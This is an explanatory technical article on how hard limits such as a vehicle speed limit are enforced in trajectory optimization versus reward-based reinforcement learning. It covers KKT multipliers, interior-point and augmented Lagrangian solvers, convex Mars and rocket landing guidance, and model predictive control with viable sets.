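# State and control constraints in trajectory optimization and in reward-based reinforcement learning

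## Trajectories, constraints and rewards

Trajectory optimization is a family of methods for computing how a physical system should move, such as what thrust a spacecraft should apply to travel between two planets or what torques will bring a robot arm to its target. It belongs to optimal control, the study of how to steer a system while minimizing a chosen quantity, such as fuel use or travel time. The subject grew out of the calculus of variations and became practical in the 1950s, when engineers could use digital computers to calculate rocket and missile trajectories. Reinforcement learning is a machine learning approach to much the same problem. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward.

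Many of these tasks have limits that must hold at every moment, not only on average or at the end. A motor has a maximum torque, an aircraft has a range of safe attitudes, and a robot near people has to keep its distance from them. Engineers in both fields have to include these limits in the problem.

A simple task shows the difficulty. A vehicle at rest on a straight, level road has to travel 100 m and stop in the shortest possible time. It can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s², and its speed must not exceed 10 m/s. Fuel, comfort and other traffic don't matter.

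### The optimal control problem

The state x is the set of variables that describe the system at a given moment. For the vehicle, these are its position p and speed v. The control u is the input that the controller chooses, here the acceleration, which is negative when braking. The dynamics, dx/dt = f(x, u), give the rate of change of the state as a function of the current state and control. For the vehicle, they are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. A trajectory is the sequence of states and controls over time.

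Next comes a measure of how good a trajectory is. The general form in Kelly (2017), in *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization*, has two parts, one that depends only on the end points and one that accumulates along the way:

J = Φ(x(0), x(T)) + ∫ L(x(t), u(t)) dt, with the integral running from time 0 to the final time T.

For the vehicle the cost is just T. A different designer might charge for energy, or for jerky driving.

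So far nothing prevents the vehicle from doing 14 m/s. The limits enter as separate conditions, which Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, set out for the re-entry of a space shuttle: bounds on the control, a set of permitted states, inequalities that tie state and control together at each point of the path, and equations for the final state. For the vehicle they come to this:

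- control bounds: −2 ≤ u(t) ≤ 2 at every time t
- path constraint: v(t) − 10 ≤ 0 at every time t
- terminal constraints: p(T) = 100 and v(T) = 0

Here, a "path constraint" is any condition on state and control that must hold at every moment of the trajectory. A constant speed limit is a simple example.

A trajectory is feasible if it obeys the dynamics and meets every constraint, and the optimal trajectory is the feasible one with the lowest objective value. In Kelly's introductory example, a block of unit mass slides one unit of distance in one unit of time, from rest to rest, with the least total squared force. The solution is a force of 6 − 12t, which gives a speed of 6t − 6t² and a peak speed of 1.5 halfway through. A speed limit of 1.2 would make this trajectory infeasible and so rule it out, even though it would still have the least total squared force of any trajectory that reaches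 the goal in time.

Computers usually work with a version in discrete time steps, where the integral becomes a sum. The MIT textbook *Underactuated Robotics* gives a form for linear systems in which the solver minimizes a sum of stage costs, one per step. The dynamics are constraints, with one equation for each step, and any further limits are added as more constraints.

### The Markov decision process

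Reinforcement learning formulates the problem differently, as a Markov decision process (MDP). Time again runs in steps. At each step, the system is in a state s and the controller, called the agent in this literature, takes an action a, which corresponds to a control. The system moves to state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent then receives a reward r, a single number.

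The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the transitions may be random, the return may be random too, so the agent maximizes its expected value. To do this, it looks for a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

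The designer therefore has to express every requirement through r. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption behind this the "reward hypothesis": whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. The hypothesis could be false, and a speed limit is a fair test of it.

Most of the vehicle task is easy to express in this form. The state is position and speed, and the action is an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². The reward is −1 for every step until the vehicle stands still at the 100 m mark, so the fastest run has the highest return. The limit on acceleration is built into the set of actions, which excludes an acceleration of 3 m/s², but nothing in this formulation enforces the limit on speed.

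### Two sums, one list of conditions

| | Optimal control problem | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | state | state |
| What the controller chooses | control | action |
| How the system moves | dynamics | transition probabilities |
| Objective | lowest total cost | highest expected return |
| Limits on the control | control bounds | the set of available actions |
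| Limits on the state along the way | path constraints | no separate place |
| Requirements at the end | terminal constraints | no separate place |
| Usual form of the solution | trajectory | policy |

Minimizing total cost and maximizing discounted reward are the same objective with the sign changed. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that puts both fields into one notation, shows this by setting the cost of step k to −γᵏrₖ. It adds that an MDP whose components are all known solves the review's general control problem "without the constraints", so the constraints are most of the difference between the two problems.

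The distinction between the two statements is less sharp than the table suggests. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that an MDP can in principle forbid a state by giving it an infinite cost, which amounts to a constraint. However, a learning program that averages the returns of sampled runs can do little with an infinite cost, so designers normally subtract a finite penalty instead. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) is a typical example. It is a weighted sum of four terms: one for meeting the terminal constraint, one for guidance towards it, one that penalizes violations of the state constraints, and one for keeping the cost down. Much of that paper concerns how large the weights have to be.

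Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, write that optimal control "explicitly supports constraints" where reinforcement learning does not, but add that many optimal control optimizers turn constraints into cost terms internally. Both approaches can therefore involve penalties, but a solution to the optimal control problem must satisfy the limit, whatever the solver does to find it. In the MDP, a run that breaks the limit still receives a score, possibly a good one.

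### Hard and soft constraints

How much this matters depends on how strictly the limit must hold. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. Here, c is the amount by which the system exceeds its limit, so c = v − 10 for the vehicle, and any positive value is a violation.

A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every time step. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint only encourages compliance, either by permitting an excess ε and penalizing it in the objective, or by capping the expected total of c over the whole trajectory, as in constrained Markov decision processes. Such a cap is soft because, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a positive cap allows states with very high c as long as the probability of reaching them is small.

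Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic constraints separately for each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, uses a much stricter version in which the system must stay inside the safe set over the entire horizon with the stated probability. If a controller satisfies its constraint with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

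The right level of constraint depends on the consequences of violating it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. Hard constraints need accurate models and tend to produce cautious behaviour. The review accepts soft constraints where the system can recover, for example from a minor overshoot in velocity. Whether a speed limit is hard or soft therefore depends on why it is there. The vehicle's limit is hard because its speed must never exceed 10 m/s.

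Research on safe reinforcement learning has mostly used soft constraints, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Soft constraints are attractive in practice because they need no explicit model of the system, since the agent learns about safety through experience.

### Plans, policies and the use of a model

Solving a trajectory optimization problem produces a schedule of controls over time from one starting state. If a headwind slows the vehicle, the schedule still applies the brakes at the planned time, so the vehicle stops short of the mark. A policy takes the actual position and speed as its input, so it can brake later. For this reason, Kelly advises combining an optimized trajectory with a stabilizing controller before using it on a real system.

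Policies are the more general solution, but finding an optimal one exactly for every state requires an enormous amount of computation as the number of state variables grows, so often only a plan is practical. Policy rollout produces a trajectory by running a policy in a simulator from a given starting state. Conversely, model predictive control turns a planner into a policy by solving the trajectory problem again at every time step.

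Whether a method uses a model is a separate matter. Reiter and colleagues note that many successful applications of so-called model-free learning rely on a model, at least for training, so the common shorthand that "control uses a model and reinforcement learning does not" is misleading. The two approaches differ in when they use the model. A predictive controller uses it before each control, so the model has to be simple enough for a solver to handle quickly. A learned policy typically doesn't use its simulator after training, so the simulator can be as elaborate as its builders like. However, the policy that drives the vehicle then doesn't forecast the vehicle's speed or check a forecast against the limit, unless somebody adds a component that does.

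A fusion experiment combined these choices by using reinforcement learning to plan fixed trajectories. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut down a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They fitted a model of the plasma to 311 earlier shutdowns and used reinforcement learning inside it to find trajectories that respect limits on four quantities linked to instability. They then programmed those trajectories into the machine's control system by hand, so no learned policy was in control during the experiment. They considered this offline use "more readily applicable" to safety-critical settings than real-time control by a learned policy.

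### Safety-critical tasks and the claim to be tested

A system is safety-critical, by the usual definition in Knight's *Safety Critical Systems*, if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. IEEE's topic page *Safety Critical* adds that such consequences impose special requirements on verification and on the evidence of reliability needed before deployment. The vehicle's limit of 10 m/s may be only a preference on an empty test track, but the same limit is safety-critical outside a school. There, good average performance is not enough, and somebody has to show in advance that the vehicle will stay within the limit.

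Optimal control seems to have the advantage in handling constraints. Reiter and colleagues, comparing the two fields, describe constraint handling as "inherent" to model predictive control and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning, though they warn that the comparison is simplified. Their example is a vehicle that must not exceed a certain velocity. They say this constraint is straightforward to write down, given a model that predicts the velocity accurately.

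That proviso matters a good deal. The claim to be tested is that a limit such as the vehicle's 10 m/s is easier to impose as a constraint on the trajectory than through a reward. "Easier" can mean easier to state or easier to make a real system obey, and the claim has to cover both.

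## How trajectory optimization enforces a constraint

A speed limit that must hold at every instant amounts to infinitely many conditions. The trajectory it applies to is an unknown function, and computers can't search over functions directly. Engineers therefore first replace the problem with one that has finitely many variables and conditions, a step called transcription, and then pass that to a general-purpose solver.

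### From a trajectory to a list of numbers

Trajectory optimization can divide the vehicle's run along its 100 m road into 30 intervals of equal duration h, so the total time is T = 30h. The 93 unknowns are the position and speed at each of the 31 grid points, the acceleration during each of the 30 intervals, and T.

The laws of motion connect these numbers. If the acceleration is constant within an interval, then

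vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + h uₖ

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + h vₖ + ½h² uₖ

The solver treats these 60 equations, two for each interval, as constraints that only the final trajectory has to satisfy. During the search, the trajectory may still contain gaps. For example, the vehicle may finish one interval at 40 m and start the next at 43 m.

This is a simple case of multiple shooting. Most systems have no exact formula for the motion, so the program simulates each interval separately from the state at its first grid point, and the equations require each simulated piece to end where the next one starts. Direct collocation does without the simulation. The block in Kelly's tutorial has the same dynamics as the vehicle, and under trapezoidal collocation, the simplest version, its equations are

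vₖ₊₁ − vₖ = ½h(uₖ + uₖ₊₁)

pₖ₊₁ − pₖ = ½h(vₖ + vₖ₊₁)

The change in speed over an interval is thus its length times the average of the accelerations at its two ends. Hermite–Simpson collocation adds the midpoint of each interval, which gives a more accurate trajectory for the same number of intervals.

The limits are easier to write than the dynamics:

- speed: vₖ ≤ 10 at each of the 31 grid points
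- acceleration: −2 ≤ uₖ ≤ 2 in each of the 30 intervals
- start and finish: p₀ = 0, v₀ = 0, p₃₀ = 100, v₃₀ = 0

The path constraint has become 31 inequalities, each on a single unknown. Because acceleration is constant within each interval, the vehicle's speed changes linearly between grid points, so it stays within the limit there too. In most systems, a trajectory can satisfy a limit at every grid point and still break it between them.

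The accelerations determine the positions and speeds, so the solver can leave these states out of its unknowns. In single shooting, it adjusts only the controls and simulates the whole run to find the states. It can still constrain the speed it computes from the simulation, so *Myriad* (2022), a set of test problems for trajectory optimization and deep learning, slightly overstates the limitation when it says that this approach does not allow constraints on the state trajectory. However, the speed at the twentieth grid point then depends on all twenty earlier accelerations, and in more complex systems the dependence is nonlinear and often very sensitive. If the speed is itself an unknown, the limit is just v₂₀ ≤ 10. *FATROP* (2023), which presents a fast solver for robot trajectories, gives two further reasons to keep the states as unknowns: Newton-type solvers converge better, and the first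 guess doesn't have to obey the dynamics.

In the older indirect methods, the engineer derives the conditions for an optimal trajectory by hand, then solves them numerically. *NLOptControl* (2020) explains that path constraints are awkward for these methods because the engineer has to estimate in advance the order in which the trajectory will reach and leave its limits. That order is easy to guess for the vehicle (accelerate, hold 10 m/s, brake) but hard to guess for a robot arm with a dozen limits. In direct methods such as collocation, the solver finds the order.

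Whichever transcription the engineer picks, the result has the same form:

minimize J(z) subject to c(z) = 0 and g(z) ≤ 0

Here z is the list of unknowns, J is the cost, c collects the equations, and g collects the inequalities. For the vehicle, J is T, and there are 64 equations and 91 inequalities. This is a nonlinear program because the unknown h multiplies the unknown accelerations. The limit takes one line to state, but Kelly warns that problems with path constraints tend to be much harder to solve.

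### The price of a limit

Without constraints, a solver can recognize a minimum by a zero gradient: no small change in the unknowns reduces the cost. With constraints, the cost may still have a downhill direction at the best point, as long as every downhill step would break a constraint. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this by giving every constraint a multiplier, λᵢ for each equation and μⱼ for each inequality:

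1. ∇J + Σ λᵢ∇cᵢ + Σ μⱼ∇gⱼ = 0
2. c(z) = 0 and g(z) ≤ 0
3. μⱼ ≥ 0 for every j
4. μⱼgⱼ(z) = 0 for every j

The first condition requires the gradient of the cost to be balanced by the gradients of the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier. The second requires the solution to satisfy every constraint. The third restricts the sign of each inequality's multiplier so that the constraint can only push the solution away from the forbidden side. The fourth requires the multiplier to be zero unless the solution lies exactly on the limit, so limits the solution doesn't reach drop out of the first condition. Under mild technical assumptions, every local minimum satisfies all four conditions.

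The vehicle example is small enough to solve by hand. The fastest run accelerates at 2 m/s² to some peak speed v, holds it, and then brakes at 2 m/s². Speeding up takes v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres, and so does braking, which leaves 100 − v²/2 metres to cover at speed v. The total time is

T(v) = v/2 + 100/v

for peak speeds up to 14.14 m/s, where the cruising phase disappears. The only remaining constraint is v − 10 ≤ 0, and the first KKT condition becomes

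1/2 − 100/v² + μ = 0

Suppose that the limit makes no difference, so μ = 0. Then v = 14.14 m/s and T = 14.14 s, but this speed breaks the limit. So μ can't be 0, and the fourth condition requires v = 10 m/s, which gives T = 15 s and μ = 0.5. The limit therefore adds 0.86 s to T. The multiplier is the rate at which T would fall if the limit were raised slightly, 0.5 s per m/s. Raising the limit to 11 m/s would save 0.41 s, not 0.5 s, because each further m/s saves less time than the last.

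In the full program, each of the 31 speed limits has its own multiplier. The multipliers are zero while the vehicle is speeding up or braking, because it is then below 10 m/s. It cruises at 10 m/s from 5 s to 10 s. Raising the limit by a small amount δ for half a second of that time would take the vehicle δ/2 metres further, which saves δ/20 seconds at 10 m/s. The multiplier for each half-second of cruising is therefore about 0.05 s per m/s, and the ten of them add up to the 0.5.

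The solver computes these multipliers together with the trajectory, so nobody has to choose them. On a 200 m road, the multiplier for the same speed limit would be 1.5 s per m/s, three times as high. The engineer would change only the distance in the problem and wouldn't need to know that the multiplier had changed.

### How solvers treat inequalities

The fourth KKT condition is hard for a computer to handle because each of the 91 inequalities may or may not be active, which gives far too many combinations to try one by one. The three main families of solvers deal with this in different ways.

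Interior-point solvers add a barrier to the cost, a term that grows without bound as the trajectory approaches a limit from the permitted side. For the vehicle, the solver would minimize T(v) − β ln(10 − v) for some positive β, then reduce β and repeat. The best speed is 8.76 m/s with β = 1, 9.81 m/s with β = 0.1, and 9.98 m/s with β = 0.01. As β shrinks, the ratio β/(10 − v) approaches the multiplier, going from 0.80 to 0.54 to 0.50. *FATROP* takes most of its algorithm from IPOPT, a widely used interior-point solver.

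At each step, sequential quadratic programming approximates the cost by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, solves this simpler problem with the inequalities included, and moves to the solution. From a first guess of 8 m/s, the quadratic approximation of T(v) has its minimum at 10.7 m/s, which is above the limit, so the first step ends at 10 m/s. The second step stays there and returns the multiplier 0.5.

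Augmented Lagrangian solvers use a penalty and a multiplier together. In the vehicle's case, with a penalty weight of 1, the solver minimizes

T(v) + ½ max(0, μ + v − 10)²

starting from μ = 0. After each round it adds the remaining excess, v − 10, to μ.

| Round | Multiplier used | Speed found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 10.07 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 10.01 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 10.002 |

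These cost terms inside the solver, which Wang, So and colleagues pointed out, could make a constraint look like a penalty under another name.

The first round in the table uses an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight, and its solution exceeds the limit by 0.42 m/s. A designer who stopped there, as one does after writing a fixed penalty into a reward, would have a vehicle that exceeds the limit. The solver instead measures the excess, corrects the multiplier and repeats until the excess is below the engineer's tolerance. The excess shrinks about sixfold in each round, even though the penalty weight stays at 1. At the end, the solver reports the remaining violation, or a failure if it can't get within the tolerance. An engineer who can't accept even 0.002 m/s of excess can tighten the tolerance or set the limit at 9.99 m/s.

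Some solvers therefore use penalties internally, but the guarantee comes from the loop around them. Some learning algorithms also run a loop of this kind.

### What convexity adds

The KKT conditions identify a local minimum, which may not be the best solution. Kelly compares the solver to a climber who always walks uphill and may end up on the lower of two hills. Constraints make this worse because the solver can't find a feasible trajectory from some starting guesses, even when one exists. The engineer then doesn't know whether the task is impossible or the search went wrong.

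Convex problems don't have this difficulty. A problem is convex if the cost function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, and if any weighted average of two solutions that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. Every local minimum is then a global one. According to *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021), the solver needs no initial guess. It finds the global optimum if any solution satisfies the constraints, and otherwise returns a proof that none does. The amount of computation also has an upper limit that one can calculate in advance, which general nonlinear programs lack.

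The vehicle's problem becomes convex if the engineer fixes the total time, because h is then a known number and all the equations and limits are linear. Suppose the engineer sets the total time to 14.9 s. The speed at time t can't exceed 2t, because acceleration is limited, or 2(14.9 − t), because the vehicle has to stop by the end. It also can't exceed the speed limit of 10 m/s. Integrating the lowest of these three bounds over the run gives 99 m, so no schedule of accelerations can cover 100 m in that time. A convex solver proves infeasibility in a similar way, by combining the constraints with suitable weights to derive a contradiction. The engineer can approach the true minimum of 15 s by trying different times.

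Few practical problems are convex as they stand, often because of obstacles. A robot can pass to the left or right of a pillar, but the average of the two paths goes through it.

### Landing a rocket

Engineers found a way round this for rocket landing. A spacecraft that has released its parachute above Mars must use its engines and limited fuel to get from wherever the wind has carried it to its landing site. Mission control is too far away to help, so the onboard computer has to find a trajectory within seconds. That computer is slow by ordinary standards. Malyuta and colleagues point out that the Perseverance rover landed in 2021 with a 20-year-old type of processor. Blackmore explains in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that the spacecraft will crash if the computer finds no feasible trajectory in time. If it finds one that is feasible but wasteful, the spacecraft may run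 out of propellant and crash.

Acikmese and Ploen (2007), in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, turned the minimum-fuel version of this problem into a convex one. Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf (2010), in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization*, extended it to cases where the lander can't reach its target. Their simulated lander has these constraints:

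- Thrust must stay between 4,972 N and 13,260 N, because the engines can't throttle below a certain level once they are running.
- The lander must stay inside a wide cone that rises from the landing point at 4° to the ground, which rules out shallow approaches and flight below the surface.
- The lander starts with a mass of 1,905 kg, and at most 400 kg of that is fuel it can burn.
- It must arrive at zero altitude with zero velocity.

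Some earlier onboard methods used formulas that ignored such limits. The computer then checked the resulting trajectory and rejected it if it broke one. According to Blackmore and colleagues, this approach shrinks the region from which a lander can return to its target by a factor of ten or more, because many rejected cases have a feasible trajectory that the formula doesn't find.

The lower limit on thrust causes difficulty for a convex solver. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both permitted, but their average is zero thrust, which the engines can't deliver. Acikmese and Ploen dealt with this by adding an unknown, Γ, which acts as a thrust allowance. The allowance must lie between the two thrust limits, the actual thrust may be anything up to the allowance, and the lander burns fuel in proportion to the allowance rather than the thrust. These conditions are convex,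 but they are too loose, because they permit a thrust below the engines' minimum as long as the lander burns enough fuel for a larger thrust.

The method is safe because the best trajectory never uses this freedom. Every trajectory the real engines can fly is also available in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed optimum burns no more fuel than the real one. If the thrust equals the allowance throughout the relaxed optimum, the real engines can fly it, so it is also the real optimum.

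To show that the thrust does equal the allowance, the proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, the continuous-time counterpart of the KKT conditions. The principle attaches a time-varying multiplier to each equation of motion. At each instant, the thrust must maximize its dot product with the velocity's multiplier, so unless that multiplier is zero, the thrust points in the same direction as the multiplier and its magnitude equals the allowance. With constant gravity and no air resistance, the multiplier changes linearly with time, so it is zero either at most one instant or throughout. If it were zero throughout, all the other multipliers would be zero too, which the principle forbids.

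*Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021) calls such a reformulation "lossless" if it neither removes solutions nor adds any. The argument above does not establish this for trajectories that touch the boundary of the cone, because one of the multipliers can jump when they do. The 2007 paper left out the condition that the trajectory must stay clear of the boundary. Blackmore and colleagues added it and extended the proof to trajectories that touch the boundary once. The extended proof covers all the Mars trajectories they computed. It does not cover trajectories that run along the boundary for a while, although the ones they constructed also respected the thrust limits.

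The lander gets lighter as it burns fuel, which makes the equations of motion nonlinear. A change of variables, to thrust per unit of mass and the logarithm of the mass, makes the equations linear but the thrust limits curved, so Blackmore and colleagues approximate the curves with simpler ones. The approximations are conservative, so the real thrust limits still hold, but they exclude a small number of permitted trajectories.

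Two of their simulations show why the solver's guarantees matter. In both, the lander starts 1,500 m up and about 2 km to the side of its target, falling at 75 m/s and drifting away at 100 m/s. In the first case, the solver found a trajectory that reaches the target using 399.4 kg of the lander's 400 kg of fuel. With a slightly less efficient trajectory, the lander would have missed. In the second case, the lander also had a sideways velocity of 40 m/s. The solver found that reaching the target would take at least 414 kg of fuel, so the target was out of reach. The extended algorithm then found a safe landing 404 m from the target that used all 400 kg.

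To get this second answer, the algorithm first minimizes the distance to the target and then finds the trajectory that lands at that distance using the least fuel. The more usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of distance and fuel, but Blackmore and colleagues avoided this because engineers typically choose the weights ad hoc, and the resulting compromise need not make physical sense. Designers of reward functions face the same problem.

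Each of these runs took more than 14 s on a laptop, which is far too long for a 78 s descent. Sprague (2024) reports in *Onboard decision-making record* that researchers at the University of Washington have since brought the computation for powered descent below one second, which meets NASA's requirement.

The method has also been tested in flight. On 20 September 2013, a Masten Xombie test rocket took off heading away from its landing site, and a version of the algorithm named G-FOLD computed a path back during the flight, with a diversion of 0.8 km. Compared with the Curiosity rover's landing software, NASA estimated that G-FOLD could divert a lander of that class six times as far. JPL's *Successful Test Flights for Mars Landing Technology* describes two more flights in December 2014, which combined G-FOLD with a camera system that works out the rocket's position from images of the ground.

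SpaceX's Falcon 9 is the best-known case, though less about it is public. Blackmore, who worked on it, writes that the company uses CVXGEN, a code generator for convex optimization, to produce its flight software. The rocket has to land within about 10 m of its target on a drone ship. He doesn't specify the algorithm, but Malyuta and colleagues hypothesize that it is closely related to the Mars method. It can't be identical, because Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense as that of Mars. The planner therefore has to include aerodynamic forces, which the proof for Mars leaves out.

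When no such reformulation makes a problem convex, engineers often use sequential convex programming. The algorithm replaces everything nonconvex with a linear approximation around the current trajectory, solves the resulting convex problem within a region where the approximation is accurate, and repeats. It applies to far more problems than reformulation does, including those with obstacles, and NASA has tested a version aboard Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Malyuta and colleagues, who developed two of the leading algorithms of this type, acknowledge that it has fewer guarantees about running time. Although each step solves a convex problem, the algorithm can still end at a local optimum or fail to reach a feasible trajectory.

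## What the guarantee depends on when the system runs

A solver's guarantee covers only the trajectory it returns, in which the planned speed is at most 10 m/s at each grid point. The real vehicle also moves between grid points, meets headwinds, and needs its next control even if the computer hasn't finished calculating it. Engineers have a standard remedy for each of these problems, but the remedies take more computing time, slow the vehicle, or give up part of the guarantee.

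### Between the grid points

Suppose the vehicle must not pass a certain point on the road, and the planner checks this only at grid points one second apart. At one grid point the vehicle is exactly at the limit, moving forwards at 1 m/s with a constant acceleration of −2 m/s². Half a second later it is 0.25 m past the limit and momentarily at rest. It then reverses and is back at the limit at the next grid point. Both grid points satisfy the constraint, so the solver accepts the plan.

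In general, with an acceleration of size a, the position can exceed its limit by up to ah²/8 between checks an interval h apart. Halving the interval cuts this excess to a quarter but doubles the number of intervals, and *FACTO* (2026), on planning for robot arms, notes that using shorter intervals for safety can increase the running time. Bounds on the control are easier to guarantee. If the control is constant within each interval, it stays within its bounds throughout the interval, as *Box-iLQR* (2026) points out, although the state keeps changing.

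An optimizer tends to end up in these gaps because using them lowers the objective value. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares plans that meet the limits only at grid points with plans that meet them throughout. In a task with fixed obstacles, the first kind had an objective value of 5.06 and the second 47.91. The first value was lower because the plan's acceleration fell below the permitted minimum between grid points. A rocket landing appeared to need 170.1 kg of fuel but actually needed 180.5 kg. Even the convex landing problem had this fault, though it saved only 1.4 kg. The proof that its relaxation is lossless applies to continuous time, so it doesn't cover a plan on a coarse grid.

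Elango and colleagues' remedy is to add a state y that accumulates the violation. For the vehicle, with a position limit p_max, it would be

dy/dt = max(0, p − p_max)²

The solver must then find a trajectory on which y has the same value at both ends of every interval. Since y can never fall, it can only stay the same if there is no violation in between. The overshoot of 0.25 m would raise y by 1/30.

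In practice the solver must let y rise slightly over each interval, because the penalty's gradient is zero on a trajectory that respects the limit, and this breaks a technical assumption behind the KKT conditions. *Optimization-Based Formation Flight on Libration Point Orbits* (2026), which applies the same method to groups of spacecraft, needs the same allowance. If y may rise by 0.0001 per interval, the vehicle can overshoot the limit by up to about 2.4 cm, so the engineer can tighten the limit by 2.4 cm to compensate. The extra computation is manageable. Elango and colleagues' compiled program took 59 ms for an obstacle problem and 43 ms for a rocket landing.

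Another remedy is to build the trajectory from Bernstein polynomials. Each piece of the trajectory is then a weighted average of a few coefficients, so it satisfies the limit if every coefficient does. Measured from the limit, the vehicle's overshoot has coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 0 m, so the solver would reject it. However, a coefficient can lie beyond the curve itself (the middle one here is twice the true peak of 0.25 m), so the method also rejects some curves that never reach the limit.

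*Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (MacLin, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses these polynomials to plan for a four-legged robot. No polynomial exactly satisfies the equations of motion when the robot turns while walking, so the paper approximates the motion and keeps the limits on speed and clearance exact. It does so because the robot's walking controller can correct a small tracking error, whereas a violated clearance may mean a collision.

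Moving obstacles make the gaps between grid points more serious, because an obstacle can cross the path during a gap. In Elango and colleagues' version with moving obstacles, the grid-point method gave no physically meaningful plan. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a simulated flight through three moving doorways that satisfies its constraints throughout. The theorem in *OcclusionCBF* (2026), on avoiding hidden moving obstacles, also covers every instant of the look-ahead period, but the program enforces the constraints only at sampled times.

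### Dead ends

Long tasks seldom go as planned, so most controllers replan as they go. In model predictive control (MPC), the computer measures the current state, solves a trajectory problem over the next few seconds (the horizon), applies the first control, discards the rest and starts again. This corrects for a headwind within one time step, but each plan covers only the time up to its horizon.

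At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. Suppose a wall is 24 m ahead and the horizon is 2 s. The vehicle covers at most 20 m in 2 s, so the solver finds a feasible plan even though a crash is already unavoidable. A planner that maximizes progress keeps going at 10 m/s until the wall is 16 m away, where a 2 s plan can avoid the wall only by braking fully. The vehicle then brakes fully and hits the wall at 6 m/s. If it had braked fully from 24 m, it would have hit at 2 m/s.

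Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a similar emergency stop with a controller designed to brake as gently as possible. When it checked the distance only a few steps ahead, it braked too late and crashed from states in which it could still have stopped. With a horizon of ten 0.1 s steps, it avoided almost all such crashes. A longer horizon therefore helps, but it makes each optimization problem larger, and many tasks have no obvious point after which the constraints can no longer be violated.

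The viable set makes this precise. It contains every state from which some sequence of controls can keep the constraints satisfied forever. With a wall at distance d, the vehicle's viable set consists of the states with

v² ≤ 4d and v ≤ 10

At 24 m, the highest viable speed is 9.8 m/s.

An engineer can keep the vehicle inside this set by adding a terminal constraint that requires the last state of every plan to satisfy v² ≤ 4d. From any such state, full braking avoids the wall. After the vehicle carries out the first step of a plan, the remaining steps followed by one step of full braking form a new plan that meets every constraint. So if the first problem has a solution, every later one does too, a property called recursive feasibility. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) describes this property as necessary for deploying mobile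 robots safely. The vehicle may never use the extra braking step, because the solver usually finds a better plan.

The terminal constraint can't prevent a crash if the vehicle is already 24 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the solver immediately reports that no plan exists. If the constraint is in place from the start, the vehicle begins to brake 25 m before the wall and never reaches that state.

Few viable sets have a formula. The general algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the constraints, removes those from which every control leads outside the set, and repeats until nothing changes. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) did this on a grid of states for miniature race cars. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion.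 Liniger and Lygeros therefore reduced their car model from six variables to four for planning. Most of the computation took place before the race, and early results suggested that knowing the viable set made planning during the race about ten times faster, because the planner could discard more paths.

Neural networks can approximate the viable set for larger systems, though usually without a proof. Alternatively, an engineer can use a smaller terminal set that is easier to find. The simplest choice for the vehicle is to require every plan to end at rest, but with a 2 s horizon the vehicle could then never exceed 4 m/s.

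In some tasks, the viable set is empty. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) explains that the cars will then eventually collide or leave the track, whatever the planner does.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the system moves as the model predicts. Reiter and colleagues write that MPC can guarantee constraint satisfaction with respect to a particular model. Replanning corrects errors after they occur, which is too late if the vehicle was already at its limit.

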